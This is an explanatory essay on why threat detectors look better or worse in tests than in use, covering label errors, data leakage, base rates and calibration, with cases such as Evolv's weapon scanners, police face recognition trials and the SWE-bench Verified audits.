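In November 2026, the national database still ran on the old Cognitec algorithm. The Home Office had expected the replacement to be operational in 2026 but now plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also wants a new law requiring forces to show evidence from independent tests that their systems do not discriminate by age, sex or race.

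Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the police and the Home Office are relying on extra training, oversight reports and equality assessments until the replacement arrives. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, says the police still use the algorithm at biased settings. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, the inspectorate HMICFRS acknowledged steps to address the bias but said police must do more to reduce the risk of wrongful arrests. Its inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

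## How a faulty detector passes its tests

The National Physical Laboratory could count the police software's errors because it knew each volunteer's identity. Most developers take their test examples from data they collected themselves, so faults in the training data usually appear in the test data too. The measured error rates can then be too high or too low.

### Two wrong counts

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images labelled "harmless", but 50 of them show guns that the annotators overlooked. A gun detector raises an alert on 48 of the 50 and on 10 of the 9,950 images that really are harmless. The developers count all 58 alerts as false alarms, so the measured false-alarm rate is 58/10,000, or 0.58%. The true rate is 10/9,950, or about 0.1%.

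That error makes a good detector look bad, and it can also lead developers to choose a worse detector. Suppose a second detector has learned from the same annotators to ignore half-hidden guns. It raises alerts on only 5 of the 50 overlooked guns and on 30 harmless images. Its measured false-alarm rate is 0.35%, so it looks better than the first detector, although it raises three times as many real false alarms and misses 45 guns.

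The opposite error occurs when annotators label the same kind of harmless object as a threat in both the training and the test data. A test set might contain 1,000 images labelled "gun", 100 of which show toy pistols, and 9,000 images correctly labelled "harmless". A detector trained on the same mislabelling raises alerts on all 100 toys, 855 of the 900 real guns and 9 of the 9,000 harmless images. Because the toys are labelled "gun", the developers count all 100 false alarms on them as hits.

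| | Measured | True |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of guns detected | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Precision | 99.1% | 88.7% |

If the developers then correct the training labels but not the test labels, the improved detector will appear to be worse. A retrained detector that finds the same 855 guns and ignores every toy would have a measured detection rate of 85.5%, down from 95.5%.

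### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They used confident learning to flag suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged example and chose its existing label, the label a neural network predicted instead, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. In the two largest collections, they checked only a random sample of the flagged labels.

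On average, the workers rejected 51% of the suspicious labels. From this, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten collections, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the team confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

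These are minimum figures, because the workers saw only the labels that confident learning had flagged. To find out what it had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that it had not flagged. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the crowd workers, and found errors in 16% of the unflagged labels. The researchers concluded that closer to 20% of the labels in the validation set were wrong.

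More than half of the faulty labels among the unflagged images were incomplete rather than wrong, because the image also showed a second class. This could still matter for a gun detector, since an image labelled "laptop" may also show a pistol on the desk. Rozumnyi and colleagues were still finding wrong labels in ImageNet in 2026.

Correcting the errors left the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks largely unchanged. But the order almost reversed on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, fell from first with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. The larger networks had apparently learned more of the annotators' systematic mistakes, so they agreed with the wrong labels more often.

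The researchers then removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised these 1,428 images' share of the test from its initial 2.9%. At about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, while the original labels still tended to favour larger networks. The method may exaggerate the effect, because a ResNet-50 network had picked out the suspicious labels and the 1,428 images were those where people preferred its alternative. This gives an advantage to networks with similar predictions. Still, in many security datasets far more than 9% of the labels are wrong, so a developer who chooses between detectors by their test scores has reason to check the labels first.

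### Tests that reject correct answers

Faulty test data also affect the scores of language models that write code. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real software problems. A model receives a description of each problem and changes the code to fix it, and automatic tests that the model can't see accept or reject the result. These tests serve as labels. If they reject a fix that works, the benchmark wrongly counts it as the model's error.

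OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a collection of coding problems, in 2024 with the help of engineers who filtered out unfair problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description had not mentioned. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

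The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, so it covers about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the tests, rather than the models, may have caused most of the remaining failures.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required and the problem description left out, but which appeared in the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some original repairs, which indicates that those repairs were in their training data. The collection's faults therefore lowered scores on some problems and raised them on others.

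OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI has an interest in these results because it uses the tests to evaluate its own models, but the first audit lists specific problems that other researchers can check.

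### Leaks and shortcuts in security research

The models' prior exposure to the repairs is an example of leakage, in which information from the test reaches the detector during its development. Splitting video frames at random between the training and test sets is a simple way to cause it. Suppose a developer has 100 clips of 100 frames each and puts a random 80% of the frames in the training set and the rest in the test set. Almost every test frame then has a near-identical neighbour in the training set, so a network that has memorised the training frames will get a high score. Putting all the frames of a clip in the same set prevents this.

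Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed ten common mistakes in research on security detectors.

| Stage | Mistake | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sampling bias | The data do not represent real use |
| Data | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Learning | Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
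| Learning | Spurious correlations | The detector relies on shortcuts |
| Learning | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | Researchers do not compare the detector with simpler or existing methods |
| Evaluation | Inappropriate performance measures | The reported figures hide important errors |
| Evaluation | Base rate fallacy | Researchers overlook how rare the targets are |
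| Use | Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only under laboratory conditions |
| Use | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the detector itself |

Two reviewers checked each of 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping (the table's term for leakage) in 73%. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. They also surveyed the papers' authors. Of 135 authors, 49 replied, and their average agreement with the findings was 63%.

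Arp and colleagues also measured how much sampling bias can raise a detector's test scores. They combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then trained and tested two existing malware detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google's store, so that an app's origin no longer showed whether it was malicious.

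| | Drebin, mixed stores | Drebin, Google only | Opseqs, mixed stores | Opseqs, Google only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Share of malware detected | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Accuracy dropped only slightly, but false alarms increased substantially. The published precision and detection rates imply that, per 10,000 harmless apps, false alarms doubled from about 32 to 64 for Drebin and rose from about 190 to 295 for Opseqs. One of the five features that most strongly suggested a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, which suggests that the apps' origin had served as a shortcut.

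### Training on the future

Malware changes over time, so a random split gives a detector an advantage it can't have in use. Malicious programs often come in families of closely related variants. If a new family appears in June, a random split puts some variants in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector only has to recognise relatives of programs it was trained on. A deployed detector would have to classify the first variants without having trained on any others from that family.

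Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, tested the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and the share of targets detected *R*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table gives the F1 scores of Drebin and another detector, MaMaDroid, with different choices of training and test dates.

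| How the researchers divided the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. When harmless and malicious apps come from different periods, a detector can tell them apart by signs of age, such as a recently introduced Android function, without learning what makes an app malicious. F1 combines false alarms with misses, so the table does not show how much of the drop came from each.

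A high proportion of malware in the test can hide the problem completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both the training and the test data, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even with the apps in chronological order. But a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, with a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 100%. With 10% malware in the test, the same program would score 0.18.

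Even the realistic scores may be too high. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that only one, two or three antivirus engines had flagged, about 13% of the source collection, because their labels were uncertain. Arp and colleagues, who include Pendlebury, later warned against removing uncertain cases from test data, because a deployed detector will have to classify them. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that performance may remain inconsistent over time even if developers keep retraining the detector.

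### Evolv's advertised and reported performance

A US case over weapon scanners shows how far a company's claims can differ from reports of its product in use. Evolv sells the Express, a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of deceptive advertising. It alleged that the company falsely claimed the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, raise fewer false alarms than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%.

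According to the FTC, scanners in schools missed weapons and raised alerts on laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 one failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%, which Gizmodo reports was double the earlier rate. If the figure is the share of harmless students who set off an alert, staff would have to check half of them.

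The second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv advertised the centre as "fully independent" but helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If this is true, buyers who relied on the report could not tell how the scanner had performed in the parts of the test the report left out.

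Evolv disputes the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Evolv (2024) says in a press release that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language" and that the FTC did not challenge the technology's fundamental effectiveness. It adds that the settlement included no payment, and that only about 4% of its 5,323 installed scanners belonged to schools that gained the right to cancel their contracts. The charges did concern advertising, and the settlement allows Evolv to keep selling the scanner. But according to Ferguson, the complaint also alleged that the Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether that was true.

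A trial in New York City's subway had a much lower rate of false alarms. heise online's *US regulator* reports 118 in 2,749 scans, or 4.3%. Inspectors found 12 knives and no firearms, so the trial offers little evidence about how well the scanners detect guns. The 4.3% and the school's 50% could both be correct, since the sensitivity settings may have differed and students probably carry more laptops and binders than subway passengers do. School data from Rockford, Illinois, which NBC Chicago obtained, also show repeated alerts on laptops.

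None of these accounts describes Evolv's training data, so a coverage gap is only a possible cause. The sensor may be just as important. In a complaint quoted by the EFF, a digital-rights group, the FTC said that the scanners detect only metallic objects and that calling them weapon detectors is "solely a marketing distinction". A laptop and a knife both contain metal, so the scanners might not be able to tell them apart even with better training examples.

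A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. The order, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about false-alarm rates or test results without "Competent and Reliable Evidence". Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate.

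### What a sound test needs

Independent labels must come from people who know neither the old label nor the detector's score. They should also check cases where the label and the detector agree, because these include all the toy pistols in the second example. A random sample of 100 from the 955 apparent hits in that example would contain about ten toys.

Developers can keep future data out of training by training on data from before a certain date and testing on data from after it. For malware, the most recent data has less reliable labels, because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite. Camera footage doesn't have this problem, so a school could test a gun detector on last month's recordings.

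A detector should be tested at schools or hospitals that supplied none of its training data, as Zech and colleagues did with their X-ray detector in Indiana. Even with ten thousand clips from one school, a tester learns little about how the detector will perform at another, where the lighting, cameras and uniforms may be different. Testing at several schools would also let a buyer see how much the false-alarm rate varies.

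A test should include harmless objects in realistic proportions to one another, as well as to threats. A test for schools should include laptops, binders and musical instruments about as often as students carry them. Real guns are so rare that testers usually have to add staged ones, so they should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate rather than precision.

Developers should publish the number of false alarms and the number of harmless inputs tested alongside the percentage. A rate of 0.1% could mean one false alarm in 1,000 harmless inputs or 100 in 100,000. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56% in the smaller test and from 0.08% to 0.12% in the larger one. Developers should also report the threshold and the share of real targets detected at that threshold, because a scanner that flags nothing raises no false alarms but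 misses every target. The order against Evolv requires the company to have evidence for its claims, but does not require it to publish these counts.

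## Rare threats and the arithmetic of false alarms

A detector can pass a fair test with correct labels, yet almost all of its alarms may be false in deployment, because real targets are much rarer there than in the test.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the hit rate (the share of real targets that raise an alert) and *f* the false-alarm rate. Among *N* inputs there are *bN* targets, which produce *hbN* hits, and (1 − *b*)*N* harmless inputs, which produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. Dividing the hits by all the alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

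$$\text{precision}=\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}.$$

This is a form of Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use with odds:

$$\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{h}{f}.$$

The first hypothetical gun detector found 90% of guns and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so an alert multiplies the odds of a gun by 90. One test clip in ten showed a gun, so an alert raised the odds from 1:9 to 10:1, a precision of 91%. If one clip in 100,000 shows a gun, an alert raises the odds from 1:99,999 to about 1:1,111, and precision is 0.09%. In ten million such clips, the detector would find 90 of 100 guns and raise almost 100,000 false alarms.

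Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for attacks in computer logs. He imagined a small site that generates a million log records a day. An attack affects about ten records, so he treated every ten records as one event and assumed that two of the 100,000 daily events were attacks.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that catches both attacks raises about one false alarm a day, and its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) is 67%. At 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and its precision is about 2%. The hit rate affects precision much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% in the first case reduces precision from 67% to 58%, whereas a tenfold increase in the false-alarm rate reduces it to 17%.

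Axelsson compared his target with published test results. A few detectors came close, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. He also suspected that one large test, for the US defence research agency DARPA, was too easy. The test included new attacks, but he thought it used the same background traffic as in training. If so, it contained little harmless activity that was new to the detectors, so it could not reveal false alarms caused by coverage gaps. He couldn't check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

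Axelsson assumed the numbers of attacks and records, as he acknowledged, and treated all attacks as equally easy to detect. But he expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

Camera networks also produce many harmless inputs. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's software searches frames from 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools. If it scored one frame per camera per second for eight hours, it would score about 274 million frames a day. At one false alarm per million frames, it would raise about 274 false alarms a day. Staff might see fewer separate alerts, because neighbouring frames often show the same object.

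### Balanced training data

Developers rarely train a detector on data in which threats are as rare as they are in deployment. If one clip in 100,000 showed a gun, they would need 100 million clips to include 1,000 guns. Many therefore collect similar numbers of threats and harmless examples, discard most of the harmless ones, or duplicate the threats. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note that developers of medical scores often choose a more balanced mix. *Shift Happens* (2021) treats such sampling as a change in the base rate, which Bayes' rule can correct for.

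If a detector trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless examples gives a well-calibrated score of 0.99, then 99 out of 100 similar examples in the training data were threats. Because the two classes were the same size, such examples were 99 times as common among threats as among harmless examples. That ratio can still hold in a school, even though threats there are much rarer than harmless inputs.

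Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to convert a probability from one base rate to another. In odds, the rule is

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)},$$

where *p* is the original probability, *b* the base rate in training, *b*′ the base rate in use and *p*′ the corrected probability. With balanced data, *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, so if one input in 100,000 is a threat, the corrected odds are 99/99,999, a probability of about 0.1%.

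| Score learned on balanced data | 1 threat in 100 | 1 threat in 1,000 | 1 threat in 100,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

In a network that uses the logistic function, the correction subtracts the same number, here about 11.5, from every raw score. Because this does not change the order of the inputs, a developer could instead leave the scores alone and raise the threshold. To alert only on inputs that are more likely than not to be threats, the developer would have to set the threshold on the balanced scale to 99.999%.

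*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the correction for more than two classes. The developer multiplies the detector's confidence in each class by that class's share of cases in use, divides by its share of the training data, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Balancing the data may not even help much with learning. Elkan argued that it had little effect on standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. He recommended training on the original, unbalanced data and then setting the threshold. His analysis doesn't cover deep networks.

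### What the correction assumes

Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate changes, so threats and harmless inputs must each look as they did in training. Flores and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for many diseases, because an illness can become more common without changing its symptoms.

A coverage gap violates the assumption. If the harmless training clips came from offices, for example, long dark objects in people's hands, such as clarinets, might be ten times as common in harmless clips at a school as in the training clips. For these objects the ratio would be 9.9 instead of 99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the correct probability would then be 0.01%, but the formula would still give 0.1% because it can't correct for harmless objects missing from the training data.

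The original score must also be well calibrated on the training mix. If a network outputs 99.9% when the right figure is 99%, the error looks small, but after the correction the probability is ten times too high.

The developer also needs a base rate for the place where the detector will be used, and for guns in school corridors any figure is close to a guess. If one frame in ten million shows a gun, the 0.1% becomes 0.001%. Flores and colleagues propose judging a model over a range of plausible base rates rather than just one, which at least shows how much the result depends on the guess.

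### Counts from schools and the subway

Fewer than 1% of the gun alerts in Baltimore County's schools required a call to the police, but that figure doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the number of harmless frames is missing. A very accurate detector could produce the same low share of useful alerts.

In neighbouring Baltimore City, weapons are rare and the walk-through scanners that look for them also have a high false-alarm rate. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, 14,000 students a day enter 27 high schools through Evolv scanners, and about 30% of entries raise an alert. Nearly all the alerts are for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. School officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

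That is about 4,200 alerts a day, or around 750,000 in a 180-day school year. With a false-alarm rate near 30%, an alert from even a scanner that never missed a weapon would multiply the odds that a student is carrying one by only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. So a student who sets off the scanner is at most about three times as likely to be carrying a weapon as a student chosen at random.

New York City tested Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for a month. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives. If each knife set off one alert, precision was 12 out of 130, or 9%. But ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that passengers may carry. The scanners found no guns, so precision for guns alone was zero. At the trial's rate, scanning a million passengers would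 cause about 43,000 false alarms.

### Western Australia's face recognition trial

Precision can be high even when the target is rare. In a trial that ended on 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia compared passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. The Western Australian Government's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports 1,380,882 faces scanned and 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. It gives the error rate as 0.00065%, calculated as a share of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%.

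Both percentages are correct. The first approximates a passer-by's chance of a false alert. The second is the chance that an officer who responds to an alert will approach the wrong person. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that police should publish both. It cites interim figures in which eight of 209 alerts were wrong, which is 0.0009% of about 905,000 faces and 3.8% of alerts. Counts this small can vary a lot, and only one of the 83 later alerts was wrong.

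Precision was high because the system raised only one false alarm for about every 153,000 harmless scans, and because its targets were more common than guns in schools. It raised 283 correct alerts, or one for every 4,900 faces. If people on an equally long list had appeared in only one scan in a million, the system would have raised nine false alarms and one or two correct alerts at the same false-alarm rate.

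In a smaller deployment with similar results, Essex Police scanned 383,356 faces and received 61 alerts, one of which was wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

| System | Inputs | Alerts | Wrong alerts, share of inputs | Wrong alerts, share of alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baltimore City scanners, per day | 14,000 | about 4,200 | about 30% | nearly 100% |
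| New York subway scanners | 2,749 | 130 | 4.3% | 91% |
| Western Australia, faces | 1,380,882 | 292 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex, faces | 383,356 | 61 | 0.00026% | 1.6% |

The New York row counts every knife as a correct alert. None of the rows includes misses, because nobody knows how many weapons or wanted people passed undetected. A system can achieve high precision by alerting only on the easiest cases. In the Essex trial with paid actors, the software rarely misidentified anyone but recognised only about half the people on the list.

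A correct alert also means only that the face matched. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the real error rate would depend on how many of the 122 people arrested were convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). Conviction rates would measure something else, since a person acquitted in court may still have been correctly matched. But his objection shows the limits of the police figure. Half the alerts led officers to registered sex offenders, and the published totals don't show how many of those encounters served a purpose.

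### When false alarms are worth it

Accepting low precision can be rational when a miss does much more harm than a check. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. He assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, and that refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank does better to refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 3.8%, and a $100 payment once it exceeds about 15%.

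The same reasoning applies to police and security work. Rob Watts, an executive at the face recognition company Corsight, told Biometric Update that a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only for very strong matches, while police hunting an armed murderer would look at weaker ones. Corsight sells to both kinds of customer, but the cost formula supports his claim.

For a school shooting, the break-even point can be extremely low. Assume that a check costs $1 in staff time, that a shooting does harm worth $10 million, and that a correct alert has a 10% chance of preventing it. A correct alert is then worth $1 million on average, so checks pay for themselves if more than one alert in a million is real. A precision of 0.09% is far above that break-even point. The check can also be quick. County safety staff cancelled the Kenwood alert within about two minutes.

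The calculation changes when false alarms have consequences beyond the check. If one in 1,000 false alarms leads to an armed police response, and each response does harm worth $50,000, the average false alarm costs an extra $50. The break-even precision then rises from one in a million to about one in 20,000. A precision of 0.09% is still above that level, but the dollar figures are invented, and the students whom police hold at gunpoint might value the harm at more than $50,000.

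Baltimore City's scanners are harder to judge. If staff spend half a minute on each alert, 4,200 alerts take 35 hours a day across the 27 schools. That may be affordable for a district whose school board approved more than $5 million for the system. But a year with about 750,000 alerts and no weapons found is statistically consistent with any precision up to about one in 250,000, so the scanners could meet or miss even a break-even point of one in a million.

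The district's chief of staff, Allison Perkins-Cohen, said the system seemed to be a deterrent because it was finding few weapons. Deterrence would be a benefit, but alert counts can't show it. The scanners would also find few weapons if few students had ever brought them, or if the scanners missed the ones students did bring. Comparing weapons found by other means before and after the installation, and at similar schools without scanners, would help separate these explanations.

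### Searches and alarm fatigue

Much of the harm from false alarms falls on people who have no say in the threshold. After the subway trial, Diane Akerman, a Legal Aid Society attorney, said the 118 false alarms meant 118 more New Yorkers were stopped and searched "for no reason", according to Futurism. In Western Australia, officers questioned all nine people who were wrongly flagged, but arrested none of them.

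Some objections would remain even if a detector never raised a false alarm. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* notes that the number of scans was equal to about 45% of the state's population, and raises the question of whether that much scanning is proportionate. Many people probably passed the cameras more than once, so the share of residents scanned was lower.

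False alarms can also cause misses. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring them all, even with enough time to check each one. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and had no experiments from computer security to support it. A study of early British police trials, described in Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*, provides a little evidence. It found that officers sometimes discounted alerts after a false one. In one trial in 2018 and 2019, the share of matches that proved correct ranged from zero on two dates to 44%.

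Lowering a detector's threshold can reduce the number of guns that the system responds to, because extra false alarms tire the reviewers. Suppose a detector catches 80% of guns and its reviewers act on 95% of the correct alerts, so the system responds to 76% of guns. The developers lower the threshold until the detector catches 95%, but false alarms increase tenfold and the tired reviewers act on only 70% of the correct alerts. The system then responds to 66.5% of guns. The cost formula from the calibration example leaves out this effect because it treats each alert separately.

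### The Antioch High School shooting

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The school's Omnilert gun detection system was running but raised no alert for his pistol. Omnilert told Undark that the gun had not been "brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection".

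A lower threshold would not have helped, because the detector had no image of the gun to score. Tests on clips that show a gun leave out such cases. If a detector recognises 90% of the guns that appear on camera, but only half of all attackers show a gun to a camera in time, it detects 45% of attacks. A school that accepts thousands of false alarms to avoid a miss is therefore protected only against attackers whose guns appear on camera in time.

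The shooting also suggests that the chance of a correct alert preventing the harm, assumed here to be 10%, depends on how early a camera sees the gun. If a camera had first seen the gun when the shooting began, a two-minute check would have ended long after the last shot. An attacker who carries a visible rifle across a car park might give staff time to lock the doors. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that AI systems have prevented shootings in schools or similar places, though it reports that an Evolv scanner led staff to a loaded gun in a student's backpack.

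Critics told Undark that traditional metal detectors, which Antioch did not have, would probably have found the pistol. The metal detectors would have had to screen for it at the door, and they would also have raised false alarms. Omnilert now recommends running its software on every eligible camera. That could put more guns in view of the software, but each extra camera adds thousands of harmless frames a day, so the false-alarm rate per frame would have to fall to keep the number of false alarms the same.

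## Deciding quickly from early evidence

A detector that examines more frames before raising an alert usually makes fewer mistakes, but the missile or car it is tracking keeps moving while it waits. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how much evidence a decision needs for a given error rate. His method also helps show when waiting has almost no benefit.

### Wald's test

Suppose a gun detector judges each video frame separately, and a frame looks threatening 75% of the time when there is a gun and 25% of the time when there isn't. If the frames are independent, the detector can keep a running product, multiplying it by 3 for each threatening frame and by 1/3 for any other frame. This product is the likelihood ratio, which shows how much more probable the frames are if there is a gun than if there isn't.

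Let *a* be the false-alarm rate that the developers will tolerate and *b* the miss rate. The detector raises an alert when the likelihood ratio reaches

$$\frac{1-b}{a},$$

dismisses the scene when the ratio falls to *b*/(1 − *a*), and otherwise waits for another frame.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.05, the upper limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Every sequence of frames that ends in an alert is then at least 19 times as probable with a threat as without one, so the alert rate for threats is at least 19 times the rate for harmless scenes. The rate for threats can't exceed 100%, so the rate for harmless scenes is at most 1/19, or about 5%.

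Three threatening frames in a row give a ratio of 27, which passes the limit of 19. If the developers tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 harmless scenes, the limit rises to 950. Six threatening frames give a ratio of only 729, so the detector needs a seventh. Detecting a real threat usually takes longer, because some of its frames look harmless. The table gives the results for independent frames, with *b* at 0.05 throughout.

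| Tolerated false-alarm rate | Upper limit | Fastest possible alert | Average time to a decision on a real threat | Resulting false-alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 3 frames | 5.6 frames | 3.6% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 frames | 9.4 frames | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 7 frames | 13.3 frames | 0.04% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate by a factor of ten takes only about four extra frames on average, or less than a seventh of a second of ordinary video. Observing for longer does not weaken the protection against false alarms. According to *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the likelihood ratio for a harmless case has a probability of at most *a* of ever exceeding 1/*a*.

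Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz also proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Wald's test often saves at least half the observations needed by a test that always takes a fixed number (Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*). But the proof assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution (TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*), and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

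### Seven frames of the same mistake

If sunlight glints off an umbrella in one frame, it probably does so in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two frames from the same kind of scene. For bell-shaped scores that are all equally correlated, *n* frames carry as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, seven frames are worth 7/6.4, or about 1.1. Evidence that should have favoured "threat" by 2,187 to 1 favours it by about 3.3 to 1. Even a million frames would be worth no more than 1.11 independent ones.

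A data fault can produce this kind of repetition. Suppose one harmless scene in 100 contains an object that was missing from the training data and looks threatening to the detector in every frame. The detector will raise an alert on all of these scenes, so its false-alarm rate will be at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the developers intended. Raising the limit from 950 to a million would only delay each of these alerts by six frames.

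Waiting for several frames to agree works well against brief errors, such as when a blurred hand looks like a pistol for an instant. It helps much less when the error persists across frames, as when a detector keeps mistaking a clarinet for a gun while a student carries it down a corridor.

### The moon over Greenland

Older missile-warning systems followed rules that engineers wrote instead of learning from training data, so bad training data did not cause their false alarms. But engineers can also leave a situation out of their rules, and operators then have to recognise the error before they must decide how to respond.

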